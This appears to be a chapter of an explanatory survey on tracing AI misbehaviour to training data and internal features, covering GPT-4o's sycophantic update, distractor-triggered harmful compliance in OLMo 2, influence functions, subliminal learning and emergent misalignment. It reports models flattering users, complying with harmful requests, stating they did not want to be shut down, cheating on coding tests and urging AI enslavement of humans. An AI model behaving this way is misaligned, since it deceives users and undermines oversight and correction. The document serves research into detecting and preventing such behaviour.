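A year before the goblin report, OpenAI blamed rewards for a different habit, on weaker evidence. An update to GPT-4o, which it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them into impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. It called this an early assessment and reported no training run that left out one of the changes. Its checks before launch missed the problem because none tracked sycophancy and the users who tried the model liked it. Some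 expert testers, however, had thought the model felt slightly off.

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt, a quick change that it expected to reduce much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not explain why the prompt edit was not enough, but the edit left the new weights in use. The rollback removed them, along with anything else the update had improved. It was practical because the flattery had worsened in a single update and the earlier weights were still available. The goblins had built up over several generations of models, so going back would have meant giving up far more. Because the rollback undid every change in the update at once, it could not identify which of them had caused the flattery. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that, for later training, it would revise its use of feedback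 to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction.

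## OLMo 2: tracing a behaviour to training examples

Only OpenAI could have retrained its models without the goblin reward. Anyone with enough hardware can run that kind of test on OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute published the models' weights and training data, along with *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved between stages of training. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri used this material in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, published in 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire. They looked for the training examples behind an unwanted behaviour, edited the data and retrained the model.

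### A word limit that undoes a refusal

Two stages of fine-tuning matter here. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained OLMo 2 7B to reproduce example answers. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) then trained it on about 378,000 prompts, each with an accepted and a rejected answer. For a prompt *x* with accepted answer *a* and rejected answer *r*, DPO minimises

−log σ( β·[ log( *p*(*a*|*x*) / *p*₀(*a*|*x*) ) − log( *p*(*r*|*x*) / *p*₀(*r*|*x*) ) ] ).

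Here *p* is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, *p*₀ is the probability under the SFT checkpoint, β sets the strength of the comparison, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the accepted answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Goodfire noticed that the DPO checkpoint often carried out harmful requests that the SFT checkpoint refused when they ended with a formatting instruction, which it calls a *distractor*. One prompt asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor. Neither checkpoint gave a harmful answer in 100 samples. Adding "(no more than 50 words)" raised the DPO checkpoint's compliance rate to 95 per cent, while the SFT checkpoint still never complied.

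To measure the behaviour more widely, Goodfire took 120 prompts of this form from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, sampled 100 answers to each, and had GPT-5-mini score them. The rate of harmful answers rose sharply from SFT to DPO, but only with the distractor present. The effect was stronger in the larger OLMo 2 32B. A hundred samples per prompt give a fairly precise estimate of the rate for each prompt, but 120 prompts in one narrow format are less informative about other requests. Goodfire also saw the increase on a separate set of more natural prompts.

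So the distractor is the trigger, and the disposition arose somewhere in DPO. That leaves 378,000 pairs of answers to search.

### Turning answers into vectors

Goodfire represents the change in behaviour and each training pair as activation vectors, then looks for pairs whose vectors point in the same direction as the vector for the change.

It started with 8,000 harmful requests written by xAI's Grok 4, and added between one and three distractors to each. It sampled 100 answers per prompt from both checkpoints, with and without the distractors, and kept the 150 prompts for which only the DPO checkpoint, and only with the distractor, gave harmful answers. For each of these prompts it passed the two checkpoints' answers through the SFT checkpoint and averaged the activations over each answer. If *h̄* stands for that average, the *behaviour vector* is

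*b* = average over the 150 prompts of [ *h̄*(DPO answer) − *h̄*(SFT answer) ].

Each training pair *i* gets a vector in the same way:

*d*ᵢ = *h̄*(accepted answer) − *h̄*(rejected answer).

The subtraction removes much of what the two answers have in common, such as their subject. Goodfire then ranks the pairs by cosine similarity, *b*·*d*ᵢ / (‖*b*‖ ‖*d*ᵢ‖), which depends only on the directions of the two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

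Because all the text goes through one checkpoint, the vectors are directly comparable, and Goodfire does not need a crosscoder. However, *b* describes differences between the answers' text as the model represented them before DPO, not what DPO changed in the computation. Goodfire checked the vector by steering the SFT checkpoint with it at layer 20. The checkpoint then complied with many more harmful requests that had a distractor, but hardly any more that had none. This is good evidence that the direction can produce the behaviour, but not that training pairs with a similar direction caused it.

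### What the matched pairs had in common

In the five highest-ranked pairs, with similarities of 0.57 to 0.59, the accepted answer complied with a dubious request and the rejected answer refused. Four of the requests were for crude or sexual comedy about real or fictional people, and one was for a poem mocking a public figure's looks. Prompts near the top of the ranking often had detailed instructions about tone and format. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the accepted answer refused and the rejected answer complied, even when the request was for a sarcastic critique of a children's television show.

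None of the top five training examples is about lying or competitors. If they caused the behaviour, the model must have generalised from pairs in which a response that followed detailed instructions was preferred to a refusal.

How the institute built the data makes this plausible. Several models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. The best-graded answer became the accepted one, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the rest. A grader could easily grade a story above a polite refusal because the story follows every instruction, but the ranking does not establish that this is why GPT-4o graded the story higher.

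### Editing the data and retraining

Similarity is only a correlation. To test it, Goodfire edited the preference data and repeated DPO from the same SFT checkpoint.

| Change to the data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap accepted and rejected in those pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse mathematics |
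| Remove every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | No clear change in mathematics |

Goodfire compared these runs with a model retrained on the unedited data and, for the filter, also with models trained with random pairs removed. The 30,000 pairs make up only 8 per cent of the data, but they score 0.63 on the measure of necessity that Barez and colleagues use. More than a third of the behaviour remained without them.

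Filtering gives the clearest evidence of where the compliance came from, even though swapping had a larger effect. A swapped pair trains the model to refuse, so it could suppress compliance that the original pair didn't cause.

The 84 per cent figure warrants even more caution. If all 20 source models had contributed equally often, dropping every pair that involved any of the four would delete about 37 per cent of the data, or some 140,000 pairs. Goodfire's ranking methods also produced different sets of four models. The result is useful to someone who wants a safer model, but it does not show that these four source models in particular caused the behaviour.

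Goodfire compared its ranking with one based on GPT-5-mini's toxicity scores for every accepted and rejected answer, and with one from LESS, a method that compares gradients. The activation vectors did best when 30,000 pairs were removed, but both alternatives did better when the fewest pairs were removed. Ranking the whole set cost about $30 with the vectors, $320 with LESS and $500 with GPT-5-mini. The $30 excludes the search for the 150 prompts, which required sampling and scoring about 3.2 million answers. Ranking the training data with GPT-5-mini required scoring only about 756,000. For a single investigation, asking a model to judge the data may therefore be cheaper.

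All of this assumes someone has already noticed the behaviour. Goodfire also tried matching random conversations with random training pairs and grouping the results. One group of prompts showed compliance with harmful requests, even though the accepted answers in its training pairs were refusals, which should have taught the opposite. Goodfire does not claim that the grouping alone would have revealed the distractor's role.

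### Influence functions

Goodfire's method is a recent one for training-data attribution. *Influence functions*, the older approach, come from statistics and estimate how a behaviour would change if one training example had slightly more weight.

Let θ be the model's weights and *L*(*z*, θ) its loss on an example *z*. Suppose training minimises the average loss over *n* examples, plus an extra weight ε on *z*:

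θ(ε) = argmin [ (1/*n*) Σᵢ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ) + ε·*L*(*z*, θ) ].

Let *f*(θ) be a measure of the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a particular answer. The influence of *z* is the rate at which *f* changes as ε rises from zero:

*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ).

- **∇*L*(*z*, θ)** is the gradient of the loss on *z*. It lists how much that loss would rise for a small increase in each weight. Training pushes the weights the other way, hence the minus sign.
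- ***H*** is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives of the average loss. It describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights move. Its inverse turns the push from *z* into an actual shift in the weights, which is large where the loss is flat and small where it curves steeply.
- **∇*f*(θ)** lists how much the behaviour responds to each weight.

For example, if a model has a single parameter, the gradient of the loss is −0.2, the Hessian is 4 and the gradient of *f* is 3, then the influence is −3 × ¼ × (−0.2) = 0.15. Increasing the example's weight in the training loss by 0.01 would raise *f* by about 0.0015.

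A model with *N* weights has a Hessian *H* with *N*² entries. For 52 billion weights, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store or invert. The method also needs a gradient for every candidate example. The formula assumes that training stopped at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large models, so researchers usually add a small constant to the diagonal of *H* to keep the inverse stable.

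Before 2023, these costs had limited influence functions to models with at most hundreds of millions of weights. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) describes how the company applied them to a model with 52 billion. Its approximation, EK-FAC, treats parts of the network separately and replaces each part's table with a combination of much smaller ones.

Anthropic found that training texts influenced larger models in more abstract ways. In one test, it looked for the texts that most influenced a model's statement that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, these texts shared phrases with the statement, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For a model with 52 billion weights, they were about survival and humanlike emotions in AI. When Anthropic translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish, the same English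 texts had much more influence in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

A small fraction of the training data accounted for most of the influence on a typical answer, but no single text contributed much, so a behaviour probably can't be traced to one document. These findings are estimates, because Anthropic judged that checking them by repeated retraining would take too much compute, and they cover only pretrained models.

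### Newer methods

LESS, one of the methods Goodfire tested, saves computation by leaving out *H*⁻¹ and taking gradients only for a small adapter. Other recent methods are designed to follow the actual training process more closely. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a free software library with the first open-source versions of three of them. MAGIC differentiates through the training run, so it estimates an example's effect on the particular model that run produced. SOURCE divides the run into segments and works even if training did not reach a minimum. TrackStar compresses gradients so that a search can cover a whole pretraining collection.

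All these methods can name influential examples without explaining what the examples changed. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, try to fill that gap for refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They record the strengths of 75 sparse-autoencoder features on several thousand prompts, in a table *X*, and the log-probability of the words "I can't", in a list *Y*. They then fit a linear formula that predicts *Y* from *X*:

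*W* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*Y*,

where *W* has one coefficient per feature, *I* is the identity matrix and λ keeps the coefficients small. Next they take one training step on a single example and estimate the change in *W*. The change has two parts. The step can alter how the model represents the prompts (Δ*X*), and it can alter how readily the model refuses (Δ*Y*).

They applied this to 200 examples. Training on a refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog pushed a feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as one would hope. It also pushed an unrelated feature, for requests to characterise religious and ethnic groups, towards refusal.

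The linear formula is the weak point. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 68.0 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. The attributions therefore explain a rough summary of the model's refusals and could miss much of what drives them.

The retraining evidence is also limited. When human reviewers used the method's output to choose which examples to remove, accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 79.5 to 84.0 per cent on 200 prompts, or nine more correct answers. Removing examples by an automatic rule added one correct answer. Habibi and colleagues used a single random seed and, unlike Goodfire, did not compare the result with random removals, a gap they acknowledge.

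### Number sequences that transmit a preference

Anyone reading the pairs that Goodfire found could see at once what was wrong with them. But training data can also pass on a trait that no reader would find in it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in April 2026.

The experiment uses two copies of one model. In a system prompt, the researchers tell the first copy, the *teacher*, to love owls, and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They keep only the outputs that consist entirely of correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tune the second copy, the *student*, on these outputs without the system prompt, and ask it for its favourite animal. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reports that a student based on GPT-4.1 chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, up from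 12 per cent.

MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026) reports that harmful tendencies also passed through numbers, even after the researchers had removed those with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. A word search like the one OpenAI ran for "goblin" in its fine-tuning data would find nothing in a file of numbers. An owner can still record which model wrote each example and leave out a suspect source, as Goodfire did with its four suspect sources.

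In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) extended the effect to conditional behaviour. Their teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with a woman's name and for none with a man's name, although that training contained no names or French. In this experiment the student learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities as well as the tokens, which gives it much more information than the tokens alone.

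### Do teacher and student need the same starting weights?

The original study offered a mathematical reason to expect transfer between copies of one model. In a simplified version, the student starts with weights θ₀ and the teacher has θ₀ + δ, where δ is small. For an input *x*, let *J* be the table of how each output responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *J*δ. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by Δ = η*J*ᵀ*J*δ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

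δ·Δ = η‖*J*δ‖²,

which is never negative. The student moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever *x* is about. If the two models start from different weights, each has its own *J*, and the guarantee disappears.

The argument does not directly cover the owl teacher, because that teacher was given an instruction and its weights were not altered. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that such an instruction acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector during fine-tuning.

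The first experiments matched the theory. Dubiński and colleagues note that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since shown that shared starting weights help a great deal but are not necessary. They used small Pythia models, most with 160 million weights, and counted how many students favoured the target animal more than every control student did. The controls had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

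| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the last row is far above chance. But the strongest transfers between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability, so these counts probably overstate the practical risk from an unrelated teacher. Same-model pairs had no consistent advantage when students learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities.

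Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on adapters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it faded when the adapter was too small or too large and vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, at least in Pythia, so the title goes too far. The other main result from Nief, Fu and colleagues, that the effect depends on the system prompt, is more useful to an auditor. In one setting, a Qwen student named wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent with no system prompt, close to the untrained rate of 8.9 per cent. A test without the training prompt would have missed almost all of the preference.

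### Finding the numbers responsible

*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) reports that attribution scores do not reliably locate a trait in training data when people cannot see it there. For some animals, tokens that the scores marked as working against a preference for that animal actually strengthened it.

Tracing is difficult partly because the signal takes different forms in different models. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's number sequences with random ones that preserved only how often each number occurred. In Pythia, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer remained, so the frequencies carried much of the preference. In a larger OLMo model, only 5 to 36 per cent remained.

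Attribution scores worked much better in a preliminary experiment with no teacher. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained Llama-3.2-1B on lists of uniformly random numbers and estimated how far each number had pushed the model towards naming elephants as its favourite animal. When they trained a fresh copy and skipped the 27 per cent of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants, the share of answers naming elephants rose from 17 to 80 per cent. Skipping numbers at random left it at about 20 per cent. Skipping even a moderately ranked tenth of the list shifted the rate, so the effect did not depend on just a few numbers. When the scores came from the model before it had trained on any of the numbers, the same procedure raised the rate to no more than about 28 per cent.

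## Emergent misalignment: finding the internal features behind it

Fine-tuning a model on examples of a narrow fault can make it behave badly on subjects the examples don't cover. For example, models trained to write insecure code sometimes recommend crimes to people who asked for ordinary advice. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) described and named the effect. Researchers who study it choose the training data themselves, so they already know which data caused the behaviour and can concentrate on the internal mechanism.

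### A narrow fault with broad effects

In the main experiment, reported in *Nature* as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar requests. But it also replied to harmless questions by saying that AI should enslave humans, praising Nazi ideology or giving illegal advice.

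On eight selected questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time after this training and never before it. The rate was about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. It also varies a lot with the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the original study found a rate of only 6 per cent on a wider set of 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

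The flawed code alone does not explain the effect. When Betley and colleagues changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a reason such as teaching, training on the same code did not produce similar misalignment. They suggest that the assistant's apparent intent in the training examples also matters.

### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) looks for the mechanism inside GPT-4o. The researchers fine-tuned versions of the model on insecure code or on wrong advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. All of these versions became broadly misaligned, while versions trained on correct answers did not.

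The researchers then compared the models in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer.
2. They ran the original and misaligned models on the same 44 questions, averaged each feature's strength, and ranked the features by how much they had increased after fine-tuning.
3. They took 1,000 features with large increases and steered the original GPT-4o with each one, adjusting the strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.
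4. They kept the ten features that produced the most misalignment and subtracted each from the misaligned models to see whether the bad answers became rarer.

Unlike a crosscoder, this method uses a single dictionary from before the fine-tuning, so it can find existing features that became stronger but could miss new ones.

Wang and colleagues called the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature. It was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and on prompts meant to get round a model's rules by giving it a role to play. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice, satire in reported speech and sarcastic characters in fiction. Others were active on understatement, scathing reviews and descriptions of what not to do.

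These features suggested an explanation for why fine-tuning on bad code also causes bad behaviour elsewhere. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, some of them malicious or sarcastic. Fine-tuning on bad code can lower the loss by strengthening the features for such speakers, because those features make bad code more likely. They also make other bad behaviour more likely.

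Experiments with rewards fit this explanation. When the team rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for incorrect answers, it too became misaligned. A reward is a single number per answer and conveys far less information than an example answer, so the broad disposition was probably easy to reach from what the model had already learned. Some of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

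The toxic persona feature also separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one. In mixtures of good and bad training data, its activation rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad. The misalignment score was still zero then, and became positive only with about 25 per cent bad health advice or 75 per cent insecure code. A model's owner could use such a feature as an early warning, but a rise in its activation doesn't establish that the model is broadly misaligned. Activation also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That model scored zero for misalignment, although it had become more deceptive in other tests.

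### Correcting the model with more training

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the effect by training the insecure-code GPT-4o for 35 more steps on secure code, using about 120 examples. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent, which was one ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5 per cent, even though health advice is unrelated to insecure code.

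After longer training, the model corrected with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. The health examples seem to have suppressed the spread of misalignment to other subjects more than they suppressed the original habit. On a broader set of tests, every type of misaligned behaviour declined, but some had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps.

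### Why the most changed feature may not be the cause

Wang and colleagues chose candidate features by how much their activation increased after fine-tuning. But a feature can become more active without affecting the behaviour, for example because it represents the format of the training answers. A feature can also affect the behaviour without becoming more active, if fine-tuning changes how later layers use it.

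In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on four open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Most of the features with the largest changes had no clear connection to misalignment, and a feature's rank by size of change did not correlate with its effect when used for steering.

The comparison also has the practical drawback of requiring a closely related model without the fault. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI proposed a way to choose candidates using only the faulty model. They sampled two answers to the same prompt, one with the fault and one without, and estimated how much each feature contributed to the faulty answer.

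Let *L* be the loss on an answer, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. A high loss means an unlikely answer. For one feature at one token of the prompt, the attribution is

δ = −(*g*·*d*)((*a* − *ā*)·*d*),

where:

- ***a*** is the list of activations at that token, in a middle layer;
- ***ā*** is the average of such activations over a large collection of prompts;
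- ***d*** is the feature's direction, scaled here to length 1;
- ***g*** is the gradient of the loss, which lists how much *L* would rise for a small increase in each activation.

The formula estimates how the loss would change if researchers removed the feature by setting it to its average value. The term (*a* − *ā*)·*d* is how far the feature is above its average on this prompt, and *g*·*d* is the slope of the loss along the feature's direction. Removing the feature moves the activations back by (*a* − *ā*)·*d*, so the loss changes by roughly minus the slope times that distance. A positive δ means removal would make the answer less likely.

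For example, suppose *g*·*d* = −0.4 and (*a* − *ā*)·*d* = 1.5. Then δ = −(−0.4)(1.5) = 0.6. If *L* is summed over the whole answer, removing the feature at this token multiplies the answer's probability by *e*^(−0.6), cutting it to about 55 per cent of its former value. If *L* is instead an average per token, the total loss for a ten-token answer would rise by 6, and the probability would fall to about 0.25 per cent of its former value.

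A feature may support both answers equally, perhaps because it represents the subject of the question. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore subtract the δ for the acceptable answer from the δ for the faulty one. The prompt is the same, so (*a* − *ā*)·*d* is still 1.5, but the gradient is different. If *g*·*d* is 0.1 for the acceptable answer, its δ is −0.15 and the two values differ by 0.75. Removing the feature would then reduce the odds of the faulty answer against the acceptable one to about 47 per cent of their original value. The researchers average these differences over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs.

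Using the gradient is faster because one calculation estimates the effect of removing each of two million features. Removing them one at a time would take two million runs of the model for each answer.

The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant between the feature's present value and its average. If the feature is so strong that small changes in it no longer affect the answer, the slope and δ are both close to zero, even when removing the feature completely would change the answer. Researchers can reduce this error by averaging the slope at several points between the two values, a method called integrated gradients, but this takes more computation. Features can also overlap: if two directions are not at right angles, removing one also removes part of the other, so the δ for one feature may include some of the other's effect.

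### Two faults and one feature

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested whether attribution finds better candidate features than the change in activation does. Their first model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and acceptable answers from it and selected the 100 features with the largest difference in δ. For comparison, they selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between this model and an aligned one. They then steered with each feature in both lists and had GPT-5 grade the new answers.

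More of the features chosen by attribution could raise or lower misalignment than features in the other list, and their average effect was larger. The result was the same for a second model, which sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. That experiment used 148 pairs of answers and again compared two lists of 100 features.

Unexpectedly, the same feature had the highest attribution in both experiments. It also had the strongest effect when added to aligned models, raising misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. The first figure is presumably in percentage points, since the model had shown no misalignment before steering. The texts that most activated the feature were long, emotional political arguments. Steering with it produced aggressive and inflammatory answers, so the researchers named it the "provocative" feature.

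The two faults may share a mechanism. The attribution scores support this, because δ is large only if the feature is already active on the prompt and favours the faulty answer. The researchers calculated these scores on answers the models gave without steering.

The other possibility is that this direction makes many kinds of output more extreme. A grader looking for misalignment would flag the violent rhetoric, and one looking for undesirable validation would flag exaggerated agreement. The researchers also steered with random features to establish a normal range, which shows that not every direction has this effect. But random features are a weak control for a direction that changes tone, because few of them are likely to change it.

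A better test would add the feature and measure behaviour that has little to do with tone, such as errors in arithmetic or refusals of harmless requests. It would also remove the feature from both faulty models and check whether each fault declines while other behaviour stays the same. Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that some features are fairly selective. Their toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, while one of the sarcasm features did increase factual errors.

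The provocative feature probably contributes to both faults, but it is not their whole cause, because it does not explain why one model gives criminal advice and the other agrees with its user too readily. That difference must come from something else in the prompts, the training or the other features.

### Steering as a causal test

Vetter and colleagues included random controls in their steering experiments and tested the same features in both directions, which helps in judging how much steering can establish. They fine-tuned four models with adapters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then chose 126 features by reading their labels and added each one to aligned models. Of the 126 features, 25 induced misalignment.

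| Model | Highest rate from steering with one feature | Highest rate after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.3% | 26.7% |

They also steered with features picked at random from those that had changed most. In the three models they report, the random features' highest misalignment rates averaged between 0.06 and 0.20 per cent, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the chosen features. This is good evidence that the labels were informative and that steering does not cause misalignment just by disturbing the model.

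The steering figures in the table are maxima, because the researchers tried several strengths and kept the one that produced the most misalignment without too much incoherence. The figures therefore don't measure the share of misalignment that each feature explains. In Gemma 3, steering produced far more misalignment than fine-tuning did, so it must have pushed the feature's effect well beyond anything that happens in the fine-tuned model.

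A feature that can induce misalignment also may not be necessary for it. Subtracting one Gemma 2 feature, associated with declarations of absolute power, cut misalignment to about 1 per cent in all three subject areas. But subtracting the features that best induced misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not consistently suppress it. The fine-tuned models probably produced misaligned answers through other mechanisms.

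Reducing misalignment by changing a feature also doesn't show that the feature caused it. Vetter and colleagues also strengthened features that fine-tuning had weakened. Strengthening one of these, a Llama feature for statements about being an assistant, reduced misalignment after medical training from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent. The feature could have counteracted the misalignment without removing its cause, like the instructions that xAI added for Grok 4.

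### Rival accounts

During peer review of the *Nature* article, one referee questioned the explanation based on personas. According to the *Peer Review File*, the referee thought the effect unsurprising because earlier research had shown that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal, so training on a narrow dataset might simply make the model unlearn refusal everywhere. The referee also objected that misaligned answers were too rare and inconsistent to justify talk of a persona.

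The objection about refusal fits the evidence poorly. Betley and colleagues compared their insecure-code models with models trained to comply with harmful requests. The latter complied but did not become broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models usually still refused. Broad misalignment also appeared in a pretrained model with no safety training, and Wang and colleagues found it in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. The objection about personas is harder to dismiss, because a feature's name is not evidence that the model has a consistent character.

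Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that misalignment spreads according to how closely a question resembles the training data. Before fine-tuning each model, they measured the distance between its activations on each of 822 prompts and its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the training data tended to get the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of models and datasets, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each combination, which inflates the average, although the pattern appeared in many layers.

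They also changed the format of the training data without changing its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as computer code. This reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. Betley and colleagues had similarly found that questions in a format closer to the training examples drew more misaligned answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on a question before narrow fine-tuning can predict how well aligned its answers will be afterwards.

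Another experiment by Li and colleagues casts doubt on whether all such models share one misalignment direction. They trained the model Olmo on bad medical advice, which gave it a misalignment rate of 4.5 per cent. Removing a direction extracted from this model reduced the rate to 1.3 per cent, but instead removing one extracted from a copy of Olmo trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 per cent.

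They also conclude that the effect differs fundamentally from adopting an evil persona. When they instructed untuned models to be evil, the correlation with distance averaged −0.08, so closeness to the training data seemed not to matter. But that average combines +0.69 for Gemma with −0.66 for Olmo, which is almost the same as the −0.65 they found after fine-tuning. A persona learned from particular examples could also be more active on prompts that resemble them. The two accounts could both be correct, since distance helps to predict which questions trigger the behaviour, while persona features concern how the model produces it.

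Neither account explains why training doesn't teach only the narrow fault. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* proposes that general misalignment is easier to learn. The general solution achieves a lower loss on the training data for a given size of change to the model, and small disturbances affect it less. The researchers produced a narrowly misaligned model by adding a penalty during training, but it became generally misaligned when they removed the penalty and continued training. They don't explain how pretraining produces a general notion of evil that is so easy to strengthen.

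Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the harmful training begins. He ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct under two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. The main directions of this difference were similar for medicine, finance, sport and code.

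He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations. Misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent. Removing them after training instead reduced misalignment by only about a third. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

These results support the idea that fine-tuning draws on something already in the model. But removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice, so the intervention may have prevented it from representing any bad adviser. The experiments cover one model, and one of them did not reproduce an important earlier result, since training on insecure code caused no more misalignment in the graded answers than training on the same code with an educational purpose.

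If the features come from pretraining, the texts that formed them should be on the web. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the misalignment features and found stories about villains, domination and manipulation. They did not have the models' pretraining data, so these documents indicate only the kind of text that might have formed the features.

Fine-tuning on the documents did not reliably cause misalignment. The models either stayed aligned or became incoherent, much as Wang and colleagues had found with human-written data. GPT-4o-mini also wrote new questions and answers inspired by the documents, and training Gemma 3 on these raised its misalignment rate to 10.4 per cent. Training on questions and answers based on random documents raised it to 4.0 per cent. The content therefore mattered, but so did the question-and-answer format, the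 model-written style, or both. The experiment could not separate the effects of format and style.

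## Adapters: reading what a small fine-tune added

Vetter and colleagues used adapters to make their four models misaligned. An adapter is convenient for an investigator because it normally contains everything the fine-tuning changed. But it is a file of numbers, and finding out how they affect the model's behaviour takes further work.

### The arithmetic of an adapter

Most adapters follow a design called low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Much of a language model's computation consists of multiplying a list of activations by a table of weights, *W*. Low-rank adaptation leaves *W* alone and trains two thin tables, *B* and *A*, so that the model uses

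*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)·*BA*.

If *W* has *d* rows and *k* columns, *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The *rank*, *r*, is usually far smaller than *d* or *k*. The developer picks the constant α, which sets the strength of the change. Dividing α by *r* reduces the need to readjust the training settings when the rank changes. Training starts with random numbers in *A* and zeros in *B*, so *BA* is zero and the adapted model is initially identical to the original.

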